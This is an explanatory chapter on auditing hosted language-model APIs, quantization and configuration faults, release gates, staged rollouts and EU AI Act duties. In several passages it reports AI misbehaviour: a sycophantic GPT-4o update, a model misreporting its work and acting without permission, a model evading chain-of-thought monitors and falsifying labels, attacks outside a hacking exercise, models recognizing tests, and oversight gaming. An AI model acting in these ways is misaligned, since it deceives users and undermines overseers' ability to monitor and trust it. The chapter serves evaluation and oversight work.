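Asking the same question ten times can reveal to the host that it is being tested, because ordinary users seldom do it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes a test that asks the host each question only once.

The tester asks the reference copy the same question 100 times, then scores those answers and the host's single answer. For each word in an answer, the software finds its place in the reference model's list of possible next words, ordered from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of those places, so an answer full of unlikely words scores high. The rank of the host's answer is the share of reference answers that score lower. If 70 of the 100 do, the rank is 0.70.

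If the host runs the same model with the same settings, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The tester sorts the ranks from n questions, r₁ to rₙ, and measures how unevenly they are spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

With four questions, evenly spaced ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the lowest possible value, 0.02. Ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the 5% limit of roughly 0.45. In the second case, the host's answers contain too many unlikely words, perhaps because the temperature is too high or the host is running a different model.

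The method also covers more questions on the same budget. With 100 paid requests, Zhu and colleagues covered 100 questions from real users, while the kernel test covered ten questions with ten answers each. They simulated hosts that sent between 0% and 100% of requests to a quantized model, and averaged the statistical power over that range.

| Substituted model | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
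| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A test that raised only false alarms would score about 0.05, so neither method is much use for detecting 8-bit versions. Both detected hidden instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with the rank test scoring between 0.86 and 0.90 and the kernel test between 0.75 and 0.82.

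The rank test does most of its computing on the tester's own computer, which has to generate 10,000 short answers. That is easy with a model of this size but expensive with the largest open models. Neither test can check a closed model against its weights, because the tester would need a copy of them. But a customer can save a closed model's answers and later use the kernel test to look for changes.

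### A provider that tests its hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also hosts them. After complaints about other hosts, it built a test of tool calls, the structured messages a model writes to make other software do something. In the clinic, the model might write a call that looks up a patient's last blood test. A schema describes the fields the call must contain. If the patient number is missing, the lookup fails.

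Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and to Moonshot's own service. It calculates two measures. Schema accuracy is the share of the host's tool calls that follow the schema. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's model makes calls on the same requests as Moonshot's:

trigger similarity = 2 × requests on which both make a call / (host's calls + Moonshot's calls)

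In one run, a copy of Kimi K2 made 1,325 calls, Moonshot's service made 1,274, and both made a call on about 1,086 requests. The similarity was 2 × 1,086 / (1,325 + 1,274), or 83.6%.

A model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Moonshot set its threshold by running its own service repeatedly. The similarity averaged 84% and fell as low as 82.7%, and Moonshot accepts hosts above 80%. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers, the average was 76% and the minimum is 73%. Other providers could copy this approach.

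The table gives a selection of the results for the September version of Kimi K2, from 15 November 2025.

| Host | Tool calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | baseline |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

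Together's copy made calls at the right times, but more than a quarter of them did not match the schema. Groq's calls were all valid, but its copy often differed from Moonshot's in when it made them. Nebius's copy made half as many calls as Moonshot's.

Trigger similarity treats Moonshot's decisions as correct, so a host whose model made better decisions would lose points. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades. It has published half of the test requests, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* is a separate program that runs them, so outsiders can check part of its work. But hosts can tune their systems to the published requests, so results on the unpublished half are better evidence.

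Moonshot later replaced this test with a broader one, released with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings. The new test therefore first checks that the host enforces the right settings, and stops if the host does not. A five-minute test of reading text in pictures then catches gross faults in image handling. Competition mathematics problems, which need long answers, expose damage from quantization and memory faults that short answers may not reveal. The procedure takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do.

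### How Kimi lost most of its tool calls

vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving language models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot's test on a vLLM copy of Kimi K2 and got only 218 valid tool calls. Moonshot's service had made nearly 1,300 on the same requests. In most of the missing cases, the model had simply written ordinary text and stopped.

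The engineer built the prompts by hand and sent them to a lower-level part of vLLM that does not apply a template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template. Kimi's template needs a setting that adds a marker where the assistant's turn begins. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings that a template explicitly declares, and Kimi's did not declare this one. vLLM dropped it without an error message, and the model continued the user's text instead of replying.

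A second fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, but Kimi's template expected plain text and copied the list's programming code into the prompt.

The third fault was in how vLLM parsed the model's output. Kimi labels its tool calls in a fixed form, such as "functions.search:2". If earlier messages contained labels in another form, the model sometimes copied that form and wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser could not handle the shorter label and discarded the whole call. Moonshot's own service avoids this by correcting old labels before passing them to the model.

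Moonshot corrected the template, and the number of valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 218 | 1,007 |
| Schema accuracy | 88% | 76% |

Schema accuracy fell even though the service had become far better. The broken version attempted so few calls that most of them were valid, so a customer who looked only at schema accuracy would have preferred the broken version.

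Many of the remaining 318 errors were calls to tools that were not included in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents these errors with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's tool calls to the tools in the request. vLLM had nothing equivalent at the time. Four hosts in Moonshot's results had schema accuracies between 72% and 73%, so they may also have lacked this safeguard.

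### Faults that Anthropic's own checks missed

A provider that hosts its own model can also serve it badly without noticing. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults that had made its Claude models worse for several weeks.

The first was in routing. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. On Amazon Bedrock, which offers the same model, the share peaked at 0.18%.

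On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers made the model occasionally produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. In the same week, new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. A workaround that Anthropic added for a related problem in December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround. Whether the bug appeared depended on how many requests the server processed together and whether debugging tools were on.

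Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests and releases changes to a small group first, but it says these checks missed the faults for several reasons. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so benchmark scores barely changed. The evaluations were noisy, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems.

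An average can hide such a fault when it affects few requests. Suppose a fault cuts accuracy from 90% to 60% on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.24 percentage points. A test with 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it would almost certainly miss the loss. If the fault affects 16% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 4.8 points, and the same test would probably detect it.

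Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so later messages from a user tended to go to the same server as the first. A user could therefore get many bad answers in a row while a tester on another server saw none. A customer who tests a hosted service should spread requests across sessions and times of day.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. The second change seems more important, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server cannot detect a routing fault.

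### One model name, two routes

Safety behaviour can differ between routes as well. In June 2026, a researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview directly and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The same instructions accompanied the requests each time and told the model to comply even with harmful requests. Eleven language models judged the answers. By their median count, Gemini complied with 57% of the requests sent through OpenRouter and 12% of those sent directly.

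OpenRouter offered two routes to the model, labelled Vertex and AI Studio. In a later run, a stricter count gave 27 clear acceptances through Vertex and 2 through AI Studio, although both routes reported the same dated version. As a control, the researcher ran two sets of requests through a single route. Both sets had compliance rates of about 19%, so the measuring method had not created the gap.

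Behaviour under the same version label also changed over time. In five runs over twelve days, the strict count for that dated version through OpenRouter was 57, 57, 35, 39 and 19. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact pattern of change is uncertain, but the fall from 57 to 19 is too large to be sampling noise.

The experiment could not establish the cause. The routes may have used different weights, hidden instructions or settings, and the researcher had only OpenRouter's report of where each route led. The experiment also covered only one model and an unusual set of instructions, so it does not show how common such gaps are. Still, a safety result for a hosted model should record the route and date as well as the model's name and version.

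### Differences that do no harm

An equality test can flag a difference that no customer would care about. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on a Hugging Face service, the kernel test detected a difference in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%. The missing space had little effect on the rank test.

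Even a large distance is weak evidence about quality. Gao and colleagues compared hosts on programming tasks and found that distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Two versions can fail the same task in different ways, and some changes are improvements. For example, a host might add a filter that stops letters containing impossible doses, and an equality test would flag this change just as it would flag a damaged model.

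After an alarm, the clinic should therefore run the tests that matter to its patients. It can send the same notes to the service and to the version it approved, then compare the errors in their letters. If the approved version is no longer available, it can use letters saved from that version instead. The clinic can accept the difference and save new reference answers if any increase in errors is within its non-inferiority margin and the safety tests still pass.

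### Hosts that try to deceive

The faults described so far were mostly accidents, but a host can also save money by secretly running a cheaper model. Asking the model what it is will not expose the swap. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family but gave reliable answers about their size or number format less than 5% of the time. An added instruction could also make a model give a false name.

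Benchmarks are a weak way to detect that a host has swapped the model. The 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B scored 62.3% on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 62.8% for the original. A host can also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the tested model.

A host can also make substitution harder to detect by using the cheap model for only some requests. The distance in the kernel test is a squared quantity, so if a host substitutes a share q of its answers, the expected distance is q² times what it would be if the host substituted all of them. Substituting 20% of answers therefore leaves 4% of the distance. When Cai and colleagues tried this with two models of 70 billion weights, the test detected the substitution hardly more often than it raised false alarms.

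The rank test is harder for a host to recognize because it can use ordinary questions, including a clinic's own. But Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a host that knew the method. Such a host could send the real model any request likely to produce an unusual rank.

### What log-probabilities and secure hardware would add

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a word. Log-probabilities provide much more information about the model than the words alone. If quantization lowers a word's probability from 93% to 90%, the model will usually still write the same word, but its log-probability will change.

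*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses log-probabilities to monitor services over time. The method repeatedly requests a single word of output, averages the log-probabilities and compares them with earlier averages. It detected a single step of fine-tuning and cost a thousandth as much as existing methods. A customer could use it on a closed model, but it shows only that something has changed, not whether the service was running the right model to begin with.

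*DiFR* (2025) describes a method for testers who have a reference copy of the model. The tester recalculates the probabilities of the words in the host's answer and checks whether the answer fits the promised weights, number format and sampling settings. The method is designed to distinguish between small rounding differences and real departures from the promised setup.

Checking a model by its log-probabilities requires the host's cooperation. In March 2025, four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned no log-probabilities. Small differences between chips and software also change the values, and a dishonest host could return genuine values only for requests that look like tests.

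Secure hardware offers stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the host's staff cannot secretly alter. It computes and signs a hash of the software and weights loaded into it, which a customer can compare with the hash of the approved version. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B this way on one graphics processor. With 64 requests at a time, the model produced 3% less text per second than it did without this protection, and the first word took 16% longer to arrive.

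The customer then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the host, and the host has to offer this check. The signature also covers only what the hardware measured. In the vLLM case the weights were correct, so a signature for the weights alone would have been valid even though the service lost most of its tool calls. The measurement also needs to include the template, the settings, any added instructions and the filters.

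Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to trust special hardware. In 2024, Gao and colleagues considered these proofs far too slow, citing a system that took 41 minutes for one answer from a small image classifier. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of a model's layers, and covers language models with up to 70 billion weights. But its proof applies to a repeat of the calculation in a fixed, quantized form, so it does not show that the host ran that calculation when it produced the original answer.

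## Deciding whether to release, and who must hold which evidence

A release gate is the point at which somebody uses the test results to decide whether a system may go to recipients. For the dictation system, those results could cover café noise, the phone build, Austrian speakers and fine-tuned copies. Some will be good, a few disappointing, and one or two may be missing because recordings arrived late. The provider should decide in advance what to do in each case, because a team that has announced a launch date will find it hard to be strict the week before launch.

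### Evidence for this exact build

Safety-critical industries often require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any of the largest training runs continues, with full safety cases as a later goal. A dictation system needs a much shorter document, which should identify the build by its hash, give the thresholds and the dates on which the provider set them, report every result including the failures, and list what nobody tested.

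A developer can easily collect good evidence about a build that differs from the one it releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released on 3 September 2026, includes tests by Apollo Research on a "near-final, representative version". OpenAI ran its own tests of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, without the safeguards it uses in production. Gray Swan, a security testing company, tested a version with safeguards switched on. These choices are defensible, since a test without safeguards measures the model itself, while a test with them is closer to what an attacker would face. But a reader who wants to know how the released product behaves has to work out which results apply to it. Nineteen days after the release, OpenAI also corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had run them with the wrong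 configuration.

A quick simulation of the whole service can catch some configuration faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank runs its customer service agents through simulated conversations before release. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. The screen caught a server that lacked the component for reading tool calls, a fault similar to those that crippled Kimi on vLLM. But in the simulation, tools that would change a customer's account return invented replies, so it does not test delays, stored data or side effects. Even if a batch of 100 shows no failures, the true failure rate could still be up to 3%. Nubank uses the screen to reject bad candidates and bases its deployment decisions on results with real customers.

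### Who may stop a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed gpt-oss, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The leadership is also responsible for revenue and launch dates. Most companies have this conflict of interest, but someone has to weigh the benefits of a release as well as its risks.

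Whether a failed threshold automatically blocks the release matters more than who reports to whom. If it does, a manager who wants to go ahead has to overrule the block in writing. Otherwise the testers have to persuade the manager to stop, and a bad build can get through because the testers were busy or could not explain what bothered them.

The people who can overrule a threshold should not be able to rewrite it quietly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra had come near the "Critical" level for hacking ability. Changing the rules while a model is close to a limit looks bad, even if the reasons are good. OpenAI still rated Astra "Critical" two weeks later.

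### Recording exceptions

Suppose the dictation build passes every test except the one for Bavarian speakers, where the upper end of the interval is 2.6 points and the margin is 2. The provider may still have a good reason to release it, perhaps because the hospitals waiting for it are in Hamburg. The record should include the threshold, the result, the reason for the exception, who approved it, what will limit the harm and when the exception expires, because an exception with no expiry date becomes the new threshold.

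OpenAI published something close to such a record for GPT-6 Astra in its *Safety overview* (2026), which states that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and Astra's contained less incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and extended its monitoring to all outside use that involves tools.

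The extra monitoring is a weak remedy for a model that is harder to monitor. It still helps somewhat, because the monitors also see the model's actions, and OpenAI expects these to reveal many highly destructive acts. But the overview sets no limit on how much harder to monitor a later model may be before it fails the gate.

### Changes that send a build back

The provider should also decide beforehand which tests to repeat after each kind of change. The following would be a reasonable minimum for the dictation system.

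| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including a retrained copy with a different seed | All of them |
| New number format, compiler or chip | Paired comparison with the trained model, and the safety tests |
| New prompt template, hidden instructions or sampling settings | Safety tests and a sample of ordinary tasks on the live service |
| New filter, or a new level for referring recordings to a typist | Missed cases and false alarms for that safeguard, then the whole system |
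| New group of users or new purpose | Local tests, after revising the description of the domain |

If a release contains several changes, the provider has to test them together. OpenAI learned this from its update to GPT-4o.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had done well in most of the review described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI scored the new version on stored tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. It also ran safety tests that could block a release, but most of these dealt with malicious users. Staff experts then spent time talking to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

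The stored tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these impressions alone, but decided to launch it.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was endorsing users' doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

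OpenAI's specification for model behaviour already had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025). Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company could have found this gap in an afternoon by listing each rule in the specification next to the test that checks it.

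The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this fault, because people often like flattery. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and then used similar ratings to judge the result. A model trained partly to please users was therefore likely to pass. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check.

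After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B results are good. Other changes included an opt-in early trial for users and public notes on the known limitations of small updates.

If impressions can block a release, almost any new model could be blocked, since somebody will feel uneasy about it. A provider can give the testers a few days to test their concerns with measurements. They could collect the answers that bothered them, write similar prompts, and have other people compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which.

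### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld in September 2026

Seventeen months later, OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before its release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported on 28 September that the model had been due to launch in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks unaided. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or had not done, and more often went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

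In NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Jain said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, which helps it finish long tasks but also makes it more likely to work around an obstacle it should respect.

| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for release | Good stored tests and favourable user reactions | Better at long tasks and writing |
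| Evidence against | Experts' impressions | Alignment tests showing more deception and more unauthorized action |
| Decision | Released, then withdrawn from the fourth day | Withheld |
| Who encountered the fault | ChatGPT's users | OpenAI's testers |

The second decision was clearly better, but the 2025 reforms may deserve only part of the credit. Testers had measured the faults in GPT-6.1, which made it much easier to refuse release. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that over the summer, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal hacking test and compromised systems at Hugging Face. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before it withheld GPT-6.1, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after that decision. NPR's report gives no scores or limits, so outsiders cannot tell how far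 the model fell short or whether OpenAI would block a similar model under less pressure.

Stopping did not cost OpenAI much time. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the successor, came out on 17 November, seven weeks later.

The Hugging Face incident also shows that requiring tests only before public release can be too late. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them widely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how limited internal use of another model revealed failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, and then restored limited access.

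### Models that recognize a test

A language model can notice that it is being tested for alignment and behave differently, a problem that tests of café noise do not have. Its chain of thought may show this, for example in a remark that a task looks like a trap, and evaluators count such remarks. The figures below come from the Astra system card. The first is for a mixture of models at work, and the rest are for Astra.

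| Setting | Share of runs that mention a test |
|---|---|
| Real programming tasks inside OpenAI | 0.76% |
| Simulated versions of such tasks | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about Astra's alignment from low rates of misbehaviour, although such a large difference would normally be strong evidence of improvement. Astra mentioned being tested too often, and Apollo had only three days for testing.

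A rough calculation shows how much recognition could matter. OpenAI simulated 54,218 programming tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34, or 0.063%. Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of the runs, which is about 5,200. If those runs were all clean only because Astra had noticed, and it would otherwise have misbehaved as often in them as in the rest, the true rate is

34 / (54,218 − 5,200) = 0.069%

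which is hardly different. At the other extreme, Astra might have misbehaved in every one of the 5,200 if it had not noticed. The true rate would then be

(34 + 5,200) / 54,218 = 9.7%

The second assumption is very unlikely, but the flags alone cannot rule it out.

The comparison with Sol is firmer. Sol received 73 serious flags on the same tasks, and Astra received 53% fewer, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% fewer if the two counts are treated as separate samples. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%, so the improvement is not explained by cases where the models wrote that they recognized a test. Recognizing tests without writing it down might still explain some of the improvement. This is a real concern because Astra controls what appears in its chain of thought better than Sol does.

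A model that recognizes it is being tested can also look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra hacking exercises that seemed to give it internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it recognizes that the environment is simulated, these results overstate the danger. AISI had not determined whether this was the case when OpenAI published the results.

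The problem of a system reasoning about its testers matters for models that plan and act. Providers of speech recognizers that only transcribe can ignore it, because those systems do not reason about their testers.

### What evaluators do about it

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to build the test from real use. Evaluators take a representative sample of past conversations and have the new model write its own replies. They look through the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common each kind will be. After release, they measure the same things in real traffic and compare the results with their estimates. Because the conversations are real, they contain few of the clues that would reveal an artificial test to the model.

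Simulated tools can still look unrealistic. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it which was real. It picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

Simulation is also poor at finding rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks has about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 54,218. Evaluators need artificial stress tests to provoke such failures, but a model is likely to recognize an extreme situation as a test. No single method can both find rare failures and avoid being recognized as a test, so a release decision needs results from both simulation and stress tests.

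Evaluators can measure how recognizable a test is before they rely on it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counts how often a model brings up testing unprompted, and separately asks models to tell test runs from real ones. The second measure is useful because a model may be able to recognize a test without mentioning it. The real runs come from AISI staff using Claude Code, a programming agent. AISI's data also include real tasks placed in the test environment, which help show whether a model reacts to the task or to the environment.

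OpenAI also has another model read the chain of thought for what it calls "oversight gaming". A model does this when it reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI suggests that tests in which the model reasons a lot about grading should be treated like tests whose questions leaked into the training data. But it acknowledges that reading the reasoning cannot prove what caused the behaviour.

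Changing one clue at a time gives better evidence about causes. When AISI edited its instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. Evaluators could vary the realism of the simulation in the same way and see whether the number of attacks changes.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires part of this process for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and promotion. AESIA's employee ranking system would count as high-risk. The table lists the main duties that apply before a system reaches its users.

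| Party | Duty |
|---|---|
| Provider | Tests the system before placing it on the market (Article 9), designs it to stay accurate and robust throughout its life (Article 15), assesses its conformity with the Act and keeps the technical documentation |
| Importer | Checks that the provider has done the assessment, written the documentation, attached the CE marking and appointed an EU representative (Article 23) |
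| Distributor | Checks that the system has its CE marking, declaration of conformity and instructions (Article 24) |
| Recipient | Prepares to follow the instructions, assigns competent people to oversee the system, and makes sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative (Article 26) |

Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a provider that picks its threshold after seeing the score violates the law as well as good statistical practice. The Act gives no figures, so a provider could still formally comply with a very lenient threshold, as long as it can argue that the threshold suits the system's purpose.

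Importers and distributors check documents but need not run the system. They must hold it back if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. An importer could receive correct documents but the wrong model file. A hash of the file in the documentation would let the importer detect the mismatch, but the Act does not require one.

Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, an employer could become a provider by using a general chatbot to rank staff for promotion. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.

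It is hard to say whether an employer that quantizes the ranking system to run on old computers has affected the system's compliance, and the Act sets no numerical test. The sensible course is to ask the provider whether its assessment covered the quantized format. If it did not, the employer can run a non-inferiority test and keep the result, which would at least be evidence that robustness has not suffered.

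The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as deciding promotions at work, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. The European standard meant to explain how to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. Providers who follow it will be legally presumed to meet those requirements only once it is final and the EU has listed it in its Official Journal. Until then, providers have to justify their own methods.

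### A security baseline and US government access

EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Developers must security-test everything they release to operators or end users. Operators must test it again before deploying it, with the developer's support. The standard recommends independent security testers but does not require them. It deals with attacks, so a dictation system could meet it and still fail to transcribe Austrian accents accurately.

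In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to access the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says this creates no licence requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, argues that the arrangement works as one. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information reported in November that the administration would not make details of the framework public. Providers therefore cannot know in advance what a model has to do to pass, which is a serious fault in any release gate.

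### Whether outside testing should be compulsory

The AI Act makes testing compulsory, but for most of the uses it lists, including decisions about job promotion, the provider assesses its own system. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need outside approval.

The best argument for going further is that outside testers find problems that a developer's own tests miss. OpenAI tested Astra by planting a vulnerable server next to very difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the server in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI recorded 60 attacks by Astra in a different scenario, so OpenAI's result alone would have overstated how reliably Astra stays within its task. OpenAI had warned that its test covered only two planted services, but another team found the attacks that occurred outside those conditions.

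Outsiders also have no launch date to meet. Laws increasingly use companies' own safety frameworks to hold them to account, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria to establish what each company has committed to. That assessment needs only public documents, but checking whether a model met the commitments requires access to the model.

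Opponents point to cost and delay, which burden small providers most. Skilled testers are scarce, and giving more people access to an unreleased model makes leaks more likely. A rushed outside tester could also certify a bad system. A government tester may delay a release for reasons that have little to do with safety, which is hard to detect if its criteria are secret.

Much of the dispute is about who decides whether a model is released. If testers may only publish their findings, the provider still decides. Testers who can block a release need public criteria and an appeals process. OpenAI supports independent assessments and stronger public institutions that evaluate models before deployment, but this does not by itself settle who makes the final decision.

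Compulsory outside tests seem justified where a mistake could hurt many people or be irreversible, as with releasing the weights of a very capable model. For the German dictation model they would be excessive, and a silent trial in the clinic would reveal more. Where the law requires outside tests, it should specify which build is tested, the minimum testing time and the tester's right to publish. Otherwise, a provider could comply by giving an outsider three days with a near-final version.

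## Widening the release, monitoring, updating and withdrawing

A system that passes its release gate will still have faults that no test found. The provider can limit the harm from these faults by releasing the system to a few people first and monitoring it, as long as the provider can still withdraw it.

### Widening in stages

A gradual rollout often begins with silent running, which the hospitals used for their sepsis alarm. For an update, the provider sends each live recording to both the current version and the new one, but users see only the current version's transcript. If the two versions write different drug names in 150 of 10,000 dictations, a person has to listen to only those 150 to find out which version is better with drug names, because in the other 9,850 both are right or both make the same mistake.

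Silent running is less useful for systems that act. If a silent driving program would have turned right but the car went straight on, all the data the program receives afterwards comes from a route it would not have taken.

Next, the provider gives the new version to a small share of users and compares them with everyone else. It should pick these users at random, because volunteers tend to be keener and more forgiving. Here is an invented plan for a dictation service that handles 100,000 dictations a day.

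| Stage | Share of users | Dictations before the next stage | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | None | 10,000 | A few hours |
| First group | 1% | 14,000 | Two weeks |
| Second group | 10% | 300,000 | A month |
| Everyone | 100% | Monitoring continues | No end date |

The plan also needs stopping rules, written before the first stage. The provider might restore the old version at once if a wrong dose reaches a patient, and pause the rollout if the failure rate is measurably higher than before. It should widen the release only when the upper end of the interval for the rise in failures is below its non-inferiority margin. Without that last rule, a week with too few users to reveal a rise in failures would count as a success.

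### How many uses a stage needs

Suppose the current version fails in 0.5% of dictations and the provider wants to notice a rise to 0.7%. With two groups of equal size, the number of uses needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise.

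n = 7.85 × (0.004975 + 0.006951) / 0.002² ≈ 23,400

The provider knows the old version's failure rate very precisely because 99% of users still have that version. The first group therefore needs only about 13,700 dictations, which at 1,000 a day takes about the two weeks set in the plan. Without such a precise figure for the old version, the first group would need more than three weeks.

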